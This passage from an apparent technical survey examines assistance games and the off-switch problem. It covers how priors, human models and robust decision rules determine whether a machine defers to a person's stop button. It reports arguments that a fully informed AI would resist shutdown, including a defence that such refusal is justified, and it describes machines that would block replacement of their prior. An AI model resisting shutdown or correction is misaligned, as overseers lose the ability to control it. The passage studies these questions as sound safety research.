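The calculation also assumes that the person's errors are independent. If the machine's model instead assumes that someone who misreads the situation once will keep misreading it, the second stop provides no new evidence. Then p stays at 8.3% and the machine carries on however often the person objects.

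The machine defers more readily when the stakes are higher. If the bad case were worth −2,000 instead of −20, the machine would defer from the start at any p above about 0.04%. A wide prior therefore gives the most protection against disasters, as long as it includes a hypothesis under which the action is disastrous.

### Behaviour that fits many preferences

The machine could learn from the stops only because it correctly assumed that the person presses the right button 90% of the time. Suppose its hypotheses also include a contrary person, for whom the action is worth +20 but who presses the right button only 10% of the time. This person presses stop 90% of the time, just as often as a reliable person for whom the action is worth −20, so no number of stops can distinguish the two. The expected value of acting stays at about −16.4 if the machine's prior makes the reliable person ten times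 as probable, and at zero if it makes the two equally probable.

Economists and computer scientists have long known milder versions of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard one. A noisily rational person's odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference in value between them. An observer can therefore infer these differences from behaviour, but not the values themselves, and many reward functions produce the same differences. Further assumptions can rule some of them out. For example, if a player who is serving wants only to win the game, the reward is known, and an observer can work out what the player believes about each kind of serve.

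Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who does not know how rational a person is. They call whatever turns the person's reward function into behaviour, biases included, a "planner". Whatever the person does, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward. More observation does not help, because the result holds even for a machine that already predicts the person perfectly.

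A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as the universal prior over programs does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- the person wants nothing, and their planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward;
- the person receives 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the largest immediate reward;
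- the person receives −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Each of the three absurd explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function yields the behaviour. The true explanation also has to specify the person's goals and biases. If that takes 100 more bits, and the prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, the true explanation starts at odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against. The odds never improve, because all the explanations predict the same behaviour. If the three absurd explanations share the probability equally, their rewards average to zero for every action, so the machine has no reason to prefer one action to another.

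Reversing both the planner and the reward function also preserves the behaviour, because a person who competently pursues R acts exactly like one who incompetently pursues −R. The reversal adds only a few bits to the explanation. Ten extra bits would still make the reversed explanation about a thousand times less probable, so a simplicity prior can offer some protection against an exact reversal, which weakens this part of the argument. Which explanation is shorter, and by how much, depends on the programming language.

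Armstrong and Mindermann give good support for the claim that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, though it remains a conjecture. In one experiment, people who had been thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these buyers would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. The prices alone are not enough to work this out, and people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

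Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. They argue that people can understand one another because of shared assumptions of this kind. The off-switch result also relies on one, that the person's veto is right more often than wrong. So the prior must not only include the right explanation but also favour it over its rivals.

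A machine in an assistance game can act as well as watch, which helps it distinguish some biases from preferences. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that no amount of passive observation can separate a person's preferences from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A block of trials in which every reward is zero makes the separation possible, because differences in reward then cannot explain what the person does. The theorem assumes that the bias depends on the person's beliefs in a known way, which is an assumption about how people reason. It does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which allows any planner.

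### Errors in the human model

Most designers choose one human model, usually some version of noisy rationality, rather than considering every possible planner, and accept that the model is only roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can then be. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all plans the same way and 1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

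If the machine misjudges β, the reliability of the person's choices, the values it infers are too large or too small but in the right order. This error can still affect whether the machine defers to the person. In the off-switch game, a machine that overestimates the person's error rate may act without asking, even if it ranks every plan correctly.

Errors about patience are more serious. Take a reward function R₁, choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and define

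R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For a person with discount factor γ, the added terms cancel over any plan, except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so the same plans are best under R₁ and R₂. The terms do not cancel for a different discount factor. Suppose Φ is 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, and the person's discount factor is 0.95. For a machine that uses 0.94, R₂ adds a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every visit to that state. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a large bonus. Skalse and Abate prove that any such error can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which is halfway to a complete reversal. The same is true if the machine is wrong about how the world responds to the person's actions.

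They also prove that, for any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, two reward functions can be almost 1 apart and still produce nearly identical behaviour. For example, a person who chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time has the opposite preference to one who does so 49.9% of the time. Confusing the two does little harm if the person hardly cares which drink they get, and the distance between reward functions doesn't measure how much they care. But an erratic person can care a great deal and still choose almost at random.

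These are worst cases, and results may be better in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong human models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. Researchers have built models of people who discount the future inconsistently or dislike risk. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring that person's preferences and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

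Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions, for instance by excluding pairs like R₁ and R₂, might avoid some of their negative results. The true reward would still have to be in the restricted set. A wider prior makes that more likely, but it also admits more hypotheses that the system can mistake for the truth when its human model is slightly wrong. Widening the prior can therefore make an error in the human model more harmful.

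### Errors about the person's alternatives

A choice is informative only in relation to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper, fuller bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

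An error of this kind can reverse the robot's conclusion even if the prior contains the truth. Suppose a person wants to avoid lava, but every path open to them crosses five or six squares of it. They take a path that crosses five. The robot thinks the available paths crossed one, three or five squares, so it concludes that the person chose the worst path for someone who dislikes lava. If the robot starts with even odds that a lava square is worth −1 or +1 to the person, and models them as noisily rational with β = 1, this choice moves its odds to about 55 to 1 in favour of the person wanting lava. A second identical choice moves them to about 3,000 to 1.

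Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that were wrong about which options a person had, in four small grid worlds, with a prior that always contained the true reward. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Mean regret was highest, at 2.059, when the robot wrongly believed that the best option was available to the person and also missed some options the person did have. It was 0.228 when the robot made only the first mistake. A few very large regrets, the largest 24.7, produced the average of 2.059. Median regret was zero in every category.

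Some errors even cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other, then every loss has a matching gain and expected regret is zero. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people had many options. This makes the worst kind of error less likely, but it does not help in the peanut example, where the robot mistakenly assumed an option that the shopper never considered.

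### People who teach and people who simply act

In an assistance game, the person has a reason to choose actions that teach the robot, so designers might want the robot to expect teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if that expectation is wrong. A literal person pursues their goal, and a literal robot assumes that they do. A pedagogic person chooses actions to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is doing this.

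Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person H and a robot R share, with subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality in the proof holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. Treating a literal person as pedagogic is therefore never better than treating a pedagogic person as literal, and may be worse.

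They then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people recruited online. Each person moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or penalised, and the robot had to infer which of the eight possible combinations was true. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just acting than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

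One reason is that people differ. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot was still right 90% of the time and beat the literal one. Real people must therefore depart from the model in other ways too. Giving the pedagogic robot a human model that predicted people better did not improve its guesses.

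Milli and Dragan give a small example in which a better model of behaviour leads to worse inferences about preferences. The example has two possible preferences, three possible actions and nine observations. One model makes the observed actions four times as probable as the other does, but it gives the true preferences a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other model. This result depends on a bad prior, which gives the two preferences equal probability even though one of them accounts for six of the nine observations. With a prior of one third and two thirds, the better model of behaviour would also give the better inferences, at 0.148 against 0.128. An error in the human model can compensate for an error in the prior, so correcting only one of them can make the machine's inferences worse.

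This evidence qualifies the earlier block-building example, in which a robot that expected informative moves built the right shape and a literal robot did not. A person who wants the second shape might place a block at the side, as a literal builder would half the time. The robot that expects informative moves will then confidently build the first shape.

### Whether a broad prior answers fully updated deference

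Alignment researchers have argued on public forums about whether a broad enough prior answers fully updated deference, the objection that a machine has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Some defenders of assistance games think it does. In a standard example of the objection, the machine considers three utility functions, none of which is the true one. The defenders argue that if the true one is added, a capable machine will resist being switched off only when switching it off really would be bad for the person. They add that a suitable prior is easy to describe, since a universal prior over programs would do.

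The description is indeed short, though no computer can calculate the prior. A more damaging objection is that the machine can't update the prior from experience without a human model. Bayes' rule can compare programs that predict what a person will do next, because each gives a probability to every possible action. But a program that outputs how good an outcome is gives no probability to anything the machine can see, so the machine needs a human model to turn utilities into predictions. The prior could cover human models as well, but it would then be a simplicity prior over planners and reward functions, which is the case that Armstrong and Mindermann analyse.

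The same point answers the argument that a more capable machine would be less likely to hold a mistaken belief such as "being switched off is bad". Greater capability corrects mistakes that lead to wrong predictions. A machine that confuses the reliable person with the contrary one already predicts every press of the button correctly, so greater capability will not correct its confusion.

Other critics argue that, in the long run, the outcome depends on whether the designers wrote a learning procedure that reaches the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many researchers want machines that accept correction precisely because they doubt that anyone can write such a procedure. Some defenders respond that the limit may be far away, and that advances in cognitive science could keep improving the human model in the meantime. This may work for a while, but it requires each machine to let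 its designers replace its prior with a better one, and a machine that treats its current prior as correct has no particular reason to allow this.

Other defenders of assistance games accept that a fully informed assistant would refuse to be switched off, but deny that this is a fault. They argue that good parents would not kill themselves because a furious toddler wished them dead. They add that a well-designed assistant would be patient. If it had billions of years to act, it could reasonably spend a thousand of them learning one fact that had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value it achieved. They concede that their argument applies only if both the reward space and the human model are exactly right, and that nobody knows how to ensure this.

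How long the machine waits before acting depends on how much it expects to gain by learning more. In the example with p = 1%, learning the action's true value would raise the machine's expected value from 6.73 to 6.93, so it would give up at most 0.2 to find out. If finding out means giving up more than that, it acts without knowing, and a person for whom the action is worth −20 loses 20. At p = 0, it would give up nothing to find out. Yudkowsky predicts this kind of early stopping in the exchange reproduced in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*.

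The two sides also disagree about how small an error in the human model would be disastrous. Defenders doubt that a machine could overlook the evidence that people do not want to be killed, especially as people can say so. Critics worry most about machines that infer everything from goal-directed behaviour. If typing out a certain computer program today would bring about a wonderful future, a noisily rational person who cared about the future would very probably type it. Nobody does, because nobody knows what to type, and a machine that did not account for this ignorance would infer that people care little about the future. Speech helps, but the machine still needs a model of how people's statements relate to what they want.

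In the same exchange, Russell objects to the complaint that assistance games only replace the problem of writing down preferences with that of writing down a rule for learning them. He says that someone asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number makes progress by writing down an algorithm and proving it correct. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but argues that a machine with a faulty rule would not let anyone correct it. Russell's comparison also depends on the proof. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behaviour alone cannot provide a similar check on inferred preferences.

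### People without a single utility function

Assistance games assume that the person knows what they want. Someone asked what they want might answer "money", and repeat it when asked if they are sure. A machine built on this assumption will treat the matter as settled, but one built to allow that the person is still working out what they want will raise cases they may not have considered, such as being rich but despised by everyone.

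If preferences are still forming, the machine can influence them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a guarantee that covers only preference changes fixed before play. They also prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally if preferences can adapt during play, as they may when people revise their goals during a conversation.

Preferences may also be incomplete, so that a person neither prefers one option to another nor regards them as equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents such a person by several utility functions, where one option is clearly better only if it is better on all of them.

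Designers usually collect preference data by making people choose, and Benavoli and colleagues show how this can mislead a machine. Suppose hotel x beats hotel y by 5 on comfort and loses by 4 on cost. A person forced to choose weights comfort by w and cost by 1 − w, but w varies a little from one occasion to the next. If w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person chooses x whenever w exceeds 4/9, which is about 71% of the time. If x were better on both counts, the person would choose it every time. A machine that assumes a single utility function treats the 29% of choices that go to y as mistakes.

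The person in this example is perfectly rational, but the machine mistakes them for an unreliable judge. As in the earlier signalling game, the machine then has no reason to defer if it is certain about the person's utility.

Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the machine learn several utility functions at once. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning no other action is better on every utility function. This is weaker than the original off-switch result. Suppose the machine thinks a new plan is equally likely to be worth (5, 4) or (5, −4) on two utility functions, and the status quo is worth (0, 0). A rational person will approve the plan only in the first case. Acting without asking is worth (5, 0) on average, and deferring is worth (2.5, 2). Neither dominates the other, so the machine may defer but doesn't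 have to. Designers would need to add a rule that makes it defer in such cases.

The remedy also does not solve the problem of the prior, since a machine that allows for two utility functions may still be wrong about a person who has three. Benavoli and colleagues use a flexible prior over functions, but they assume that its parameters and the amount of noise in the person's choices are common knowledge.

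Benavoli and colleagues propose building in a strict priority for shutdown instructions rather than relying on learned preferences. The machine first compares plans by whether they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and uses task performance only to choose among those that comply. If it relied on learned preferences and the training data left out whether the person wanted a shutdown at the time, it would learn whichever preference was more common in the data, and then tend either to resist shutdowns or to cause them. A strict priority suits shutdown because the instruction is fairly clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. It suits vaguer rules less well. A machine that gave the same priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

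## Decision theories that allow for an omitted hypothesis

Designers who cannot list every preference a person might have can still make a machine allow for the possibility that the list is incomplete. Decision theorists have several formal ways to do this. Each requires the designers to choose at least one number, which often determines whether an uncertain machine asks the person, does nothing or acts as before.

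### A catch-all hypothesis

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all, "none of the above", to the list of hypotheses so that the list cannot leave out the truth. He advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior, because nobody has a basis for choosing one. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) develops the idea into a system called open-minded Bayesianism.

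In their main example, a food inspector tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that her test strips are perfect, and that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. This result has a probability of one in ten billion in a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 in a careless one, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of carelessness by more than three million. But the result is improbable even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether the strips are contaminated.

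Until she thinks of this, contaminated strips are part of the catch-all. If the catch-all has prior probability τ and gives the evidence E a probability x(E), the posterior of a listed hypothesis Hᵢ is

P(Hᵢ | E) = (1 − τ) · P₀(Hᵢ) · P(E | Hᵢ) / [(1 − τ) · Σ P₀(Hⱼ) · P(E | Hⱼ) + τ · x(E)],

where P₀ is the prior within the list. "None of the above" predicts nothing in particular, so x(E) has no definite value, and Wenmackers and Romeijn leave τ open as well. No posterior then has a definite value either. Only the ratios between listed hypotheses do, because τ and x(E) cancel.

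Error Statistics' *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reproduces an old exchange between statisticians about omitted hypotheses. George Barnard objected that a hypothesis is useful only if it is defined well enough to give probabilities for the data. Dennis Lindley replied that statisticians calculate a posterior on the assumption that nothing new will turn up, and that if somebody proposes a brilliant hypothesis tomorrow, they will add it.

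Lindley's answer works for a statistician who reports results, but a machine has to act before anyone has thought of the missing hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their system only gives beliefs conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. A machine that acted on such beliefs would behave exactly as if it had no catch-all. To change its behaviour, designers have to stipulate τ, x(E) and the value of each action if the catch-all is true.

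The machine in the earlier example believes that an action is worth +4 or +10, with equal probability, and that the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Its designers now add a catch-all with τ = 1% and stipulate that the action is worth v if the catch-all is true. If v is negative and the person is still right nine times in ten, acting is worth 6.93 + 0.01v and deferring is worth 6.24 + 0.001v. The machine defers if v is between −77 and about −6,200, and switches itself off if v is lower still. If v is above −77, the machine acts, as it would without the catch-all, so setting v = 0, which may seem neutral, doesn't change its choice.

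The likelihood stipulated for the catch-all also matters. Suppose it makes the person equally likely to allow the action or stop it. Each stop then multiplies the odds of the catch-all by five, and five stops raise its probability from 1% to 97%. The machine can now detect that its list is wrong, which the original machine could not do, and a robot's situational confidence is a practical version of the same signal. But the machine still needs v to decide what to do. If v = 0, it carries on despite being 97% sure that every hypothesis on its list is false, because the remaining 3% favours acting. The stops do not lower v, because the catch-all has no parts between which evidence could shift probability.

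### Adding a hypothesis during use

When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, Wenmackers and Romeijn have her "shave off" the new hypothesis from the catch-all, a phrase they take from the philosopher John Earman. She gives it a prior retroactively, works out how well it explains the old evidence, and rescales the probabilities of the other hypotheses, keeping the ratios between them the same. With equal priors, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. If she had initially considered contamination a thousand times less probable than a careless kitchen, it would become only about three times as probable.

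Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derived the same treatment of ratios from a theory of choice. Their subject is growing awareness, in which a decision maker discovers possibilities they had not considered. Ordinary updating removes possibilities and scales up those that remain. Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and scales down the old ones, so that

P′(Hᵢ) / P′(Hⱼ) = P(Hᵢ) / P(Hⱼ)

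for any two old hypotheses.

Suppose the machine has seen five stops when a user suggests that the action might be worth −20. The five stops are about 59,000 times as probable under this hypothesis as under the others, so a retroactive prior of 1% gives it a posterior of 99.8%, and the machine complies. An open hypothesis space can therefore restore deference quickly if someone suggests the right hypothesis.

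The machine also has to remember the stops. In the original game, it can keep its current belief and discard everything else. With an open hypothesis space, that would discard the evidence it needs to judge a new hypothesis. It has to keep that evidence in raw form. Once the inspector doubts her strips, she has to reread "five infected dishes" as "five positive tests". Likewise, a machine that had recorded five mistakes by the person would need to go back and treat them as five stops.

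The ratio rule does not determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get. Earman worried that later hypotheses would get less and less. If the catch-all starts at 1% and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about one in 100,000. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never fixing τ, but they concede that the worry returns once τ is fixed. In a follow-up, Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. Such a person's choices reveal a probability of discovery and a utility for the unknown consequences. These correspond to τ and v, but a machine's designers have to choose both values for it.

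Openness to new hypotheses also weakens the guarantee of learning the truth. If an ordinary Bayesian's prior includes the true hypothesis, their predictions eventually match those of that hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee. Convergence can fail if new hypotheses that overfit past data keep arriving. After ten tosses of a fair coin, a hypothesis made to match all ten results gives them 1,024 times the probability that the true hypothesis does. If the next toss refutes it, someone can propose another that matches all eleven.

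A repaired version preserves a form of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving each one the same likelihood on past data as the learner's own past predictions. A new hypothesis then gains nothing from having been designed to fit that data, but this also removes the benefit that open-minded Bayesianism offered. The inspector's five positive tests would no longer support the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated. The machine's new hypothesis would stay at 1% despite the five stops, and the machine would comply only after two more stops.

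### Tempered updating

Tempered updating leaves the list alone and gives the evidence less weight. The machine raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, between 0 and 1:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(data | θ)^η.

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the machine learns nothing.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, used this method to correct a failure of standard Bayes. They generated data in which about half the points were scattered randomly around the line y = 0 and the other half lay exactly at the origin. Their learner considered polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere. The best curve, y = 0, was also the simplest and had a substantial prior. With 100 points, standard Bayes nevertheless overfitted and predicted badly. A learning rate of about 0.4 gave good predictions,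 and so did standard Bayes when the points at the origin were left out.

Bayes' rule failed here because it favours whatever gives the data a higher probability. A mixture of complicated curves did this better than the best single curve, even though the mixture's average prediction of y was worse. Learners therefore do not always settle on the closest listed hypothesis, even in a fairly ordinary problem. Something similar could happen if a machine assumes that a person is equally reliable on easy and hard choices, when the person is in fact perfectly consistent on easy ones and erratic on hard ones.

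The best learning rate η depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it with an algorithm that checks how well each rate would have predicted the data as they arrived. Treating η as one more unknown with its own prior did not lower it enough. The algorithm lets designers set the size of this allowance from data, which is an advantage over a stipulated τ, but it needs a task with enough data to test predictions.

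Tempering does not bring back a missing hypothesis. If the machine uses the noisily rational model, ten stops move its odds in favour of +4 over +10 to 74 to 1 with η = 0.4, instead of 47,000 to 1. It still believes the action is good, so it has no reason to ask. Tempering also only delays false confidence. At η = 0.4, odds that would have taken 200 observations to reach take 500.

If the prior includes the truth, tempering can make the machine slower to obey. A machine that assigns a probability of 1% to −20 complies after two stops under Bayes' rule. With η = 0.4, it complies after five, because it discounts the person's objections along with all its other evidence.

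### Robust control

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control from engineering for decision makers who distrust their own models. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derived a version with several models from axioms about choice. The decision maker has a set Q of listed models and fears that all of them are wrong. They value an action f at

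V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ · min over q in Q of R(p ‖ q) },

where p can be any probability distribution and R is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula describes an imaginary adversary who chooses the distribution that makes f look worst, but pays λ for each nat of distance from the nearest listed model. A lower λ makes distant distributions cheaper and the decision maker more cautious.

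An earlier version of the paper, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), contains a formula that needs only the listed models:

V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ · log E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)].

Take the earlier machine that gives −20 a 1% chance and splits the rest equally between +4 and +10. If it trusts this prediction, it acts without asking. Suppose it instead treats the whole prediction as one model that may be wrong. With λ = 10, the values are

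- acting: −10 · log(0.495e^(−0.4) + 0.495e^(−1) + 0.01e^2) = 5.31;
- deferring: −10 · log(0.4455e^(−0.4) + 0.4455e^(−1) + 0.001e^2 + 0.108) = 5.48.

The term 0.108 is the probability that the person presses stop, in which case the payoff is zero. The machine now defers. The adversary raises the probability of losing 20 from 1% to 12.6% if the machine acts, but only from 0.1% to 1.3% if it defers, because the person's veto blocks most of the harm.

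The machine defers only when λ is between about 3 and 11. Above that range it acts without asking. Below it, the machine switches itself off, because the adversary can also make the person's mistakes more common, and even deferring then looks worse than switching off. Under an axiom that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call caution, the decision maker prefers a sure outcome to an uncertain one unless their considered judgement clearly favours the uncertain one. In the off-switch game, only switching off has a sure outcome, so caution favours switching off. Robust control therefore leads to deference only when the person's veto removes more risk than their mistakes add.

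The method also does not help when an outcome is missing altogether. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives positive probability to something that q rules out, so the adversary can never choose such a p. If the machine considers only +4 and +10, the worst result of acting is +4, while deferring may yield zero if the person stops a good action. The machine then acts however small λ is. Robust control corrects for wrong probabilities, but only over outcomes the designers have listed. A different measure of distance could give unlisted outcomes a finite penalty, but designers would have to specify those outcomes and how bad they would be.

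Economists have calibrated λ by asking how easily the available data could distinguish the adversary's distribution from the original model. If the two are hard to tell apart, it is reasonable to guard against the adversary's distribution. This works for a central bank with decades of statistics, but a household robot facing an unfamiliar task has little data to rule anything out, so the same test would justify guarding against even extreme distributions.

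In some problems, fear that the model is wrong doesn't change the best decision. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, considers a regulator who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. With enough data, she should make the same decision as if she trusted the model completely, however much she fears that it is wrong. The same holds for estimating the drug's effect. This is because the feared errors lie equally on both sides of the reference model and the losses are symmetrical too. The regulator can only approve or reject, so the result doesn't cover a machine that can also ask. But Adusumilli also points out that a more flexible model of the trial data cannot show how Pennsylvania differs from the rest of the country. A machine has the same problem if it predicts behaviour well but is wrong about how behaviour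 relates to preferences.

### Concern that grows with unexplained evidence

With a fixed λ, a machine is as worried after a thousand accurate predictions as it was at the start. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, makes the concern depend on how well the listed models have explained the evidence. Let k be the level of concern, equal to 1/λ. The agent updates its beliefs μ over the listed models by Bayes' rule and values an action at the average

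Σ μ(q) · min over p of { E_p[u] + R(p ‖ q)/k }.

After t observations, the concern is

kₜ = (1/ct) · log(best likelihood under any distribution / best likelihood under a listed model),

where c is a constant that the designers choose. (If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the comparison has to use a restricted class of distributions.) If the listed models contain the truth, kₜ shrinks to zero. If they do not, and the agent's behaviour settles down, kₜ approaches the divergence between the truth and the closest listed model, divided by c.

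Lanzani gives the example of an agent who can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays nothing. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%. An ordinary Bayesian becomes convinced of 40%, bets on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the concern approaches 0.081/c. The agent prefers betting on tails to staying out only if the concern is below 0.405, so it stops betting for any c below 0.2. It never bets on heads, which would gain 0.2 per round on average.

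The long-run results depend on how quickly the agent loses faith in its models. If the listed models are wrong and the agent excuses their failures too readily, any action it settles on is one that an ordinary Bayesian might choose after converging to the closest wrong hypothesis. If it is too demanding, it ends up preparing for the worst outcome that its models allow. Lanzani's rule lies between these extremes. For any given decision problem that meets certain conditions, some value of c ensures two things:

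- the agent's average payoff is eventually no more than a chosen small amount below what it could guarantee whatever happened;
- if some listed model is close enough to the truth, its average payoff is also eventually within that amount of the best possible.

Ordinary Bayesian choice fails the first test in some problems, as with the coin, and always preparing for the worst fails the second. But no single c works for every problem, so designers need to know the payoffs to choose it. The guarantee also requires that the same listed model fits best whatever the agent does, which may not hold for an assistant that learns different things by asking and by acting. The guarantee covers an agent that considers only its immediate payoff.

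Two of Lanzani's economic examples show when this kind of caution is useful. A firm that wrongly believes its output has no effect on prices produces too much. When its model fails to explain the prices it sees, the firm becomes more cautious and produces less, which is an improvement. A buyer who does not realise that better goods have higher asking prices bids too low. Caution makes buying look even riskier, which can worsen the mistake. Since caution reduces production in one case and bids in the other, it helps only if the agent was producing or bidding too much.

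Caution in an assistance game can also reduce deference. This can happen if the machine that gives −20 a 1% chance, with λ = 10 (so k = 0.1), treats +4, +10 and −20 as three separate models. The action's value is certain within each model, so the adversary cannot make acting look worse, but it can make deferring look worse because the value of deferring still depends on whether the person makes a mistake. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' criterion takes the lowest value over the three models, while Lanzani's takes the average.

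| How the machine treats its uncertainty | Acting | Deferring | Switching off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 6.73 | 6.22 | 0 | Act |
| Robust control, one combined model | 5.31 | 5.48 | 0 | Defer |
| Robust control, lowest of three models | −20 | −4.94 | 0 | Switch off |
| Robust control, average of three models | 6.73 | 5.86 | 0 | Act |

In the last three rows, the machine has the same information and the same λ, but its choice depends on whether its designers treat ignorance about U as uncertainty within one model or between several. Nothing about the person determines which treatment is correct. Lanzani's long-run theorems do not cover the three-model version, because they assume that no listed model rules out anything that can happen. They also do not cover the original machine, because its models rule out −20.

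Because kₜ is an average, earlier accurate predictions can also hide a new failure. Suppose a person has judged 1,000 routine proposals and stopped exactly 100 of them, as the machine's models predict. The machine then tries a new kind of action, and the person stops it five times in a row. If those five stops were the machine's only evidence, the average log-likelihood ratio would be 2.3. With the 1,000 routine proposals included, it is 0.011, even if the machine analyses the new action separately. Designers could keep a separate average for each kind of task, but they would need to recognise which tasks were new.

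The agent's behaviour may never settle. In Lanzani's model of monetary policy, a central bank starts with a conservative policy whose results its models explain well, so it becomes less concerned that the models are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. Inflation then varies more than the models predict, so its concern rises and it returns to the conservative policy. An assistant with a similar rule could alternate between asking for permission and acting alone, and the person would bear the consequences each time it lapsed into acting alone.

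### Sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesianism

A machine can also replace its single prior with a set of probability distributions and judge each action by its lowest expected value over the set. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, if the set contains only the listed models, this rule is the limit of their criterion as λ becomes infinite. They call such a decision maker neutral towards misspecification, because the decision maker allows for uncertainty about which model is right but not for the possibility that all are wrong. The set protects against an omitted hypothesis only if it extends beyond the models that the designers find plausible.

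Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning on such sets. It assumes that a machine is smaller than the world it acts in, so the machine cannot hold a complete and exact hypothesis about that world. Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions that can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis could be that a person's vetoes are right at least 90% of the time, with no assumption about what the person wants. If the true distribution is in the set, the machine's expected payoff is at least the minimum it calculated. With a suitable collection of these hypotheses, a machine can also learn to do about as well as a true hypothesis in the collection guarantees. The machine keeps track of payoffs in situations that did not arise, because otherwise updating its set could lead it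 to abandon a plan it had earlier judged best.

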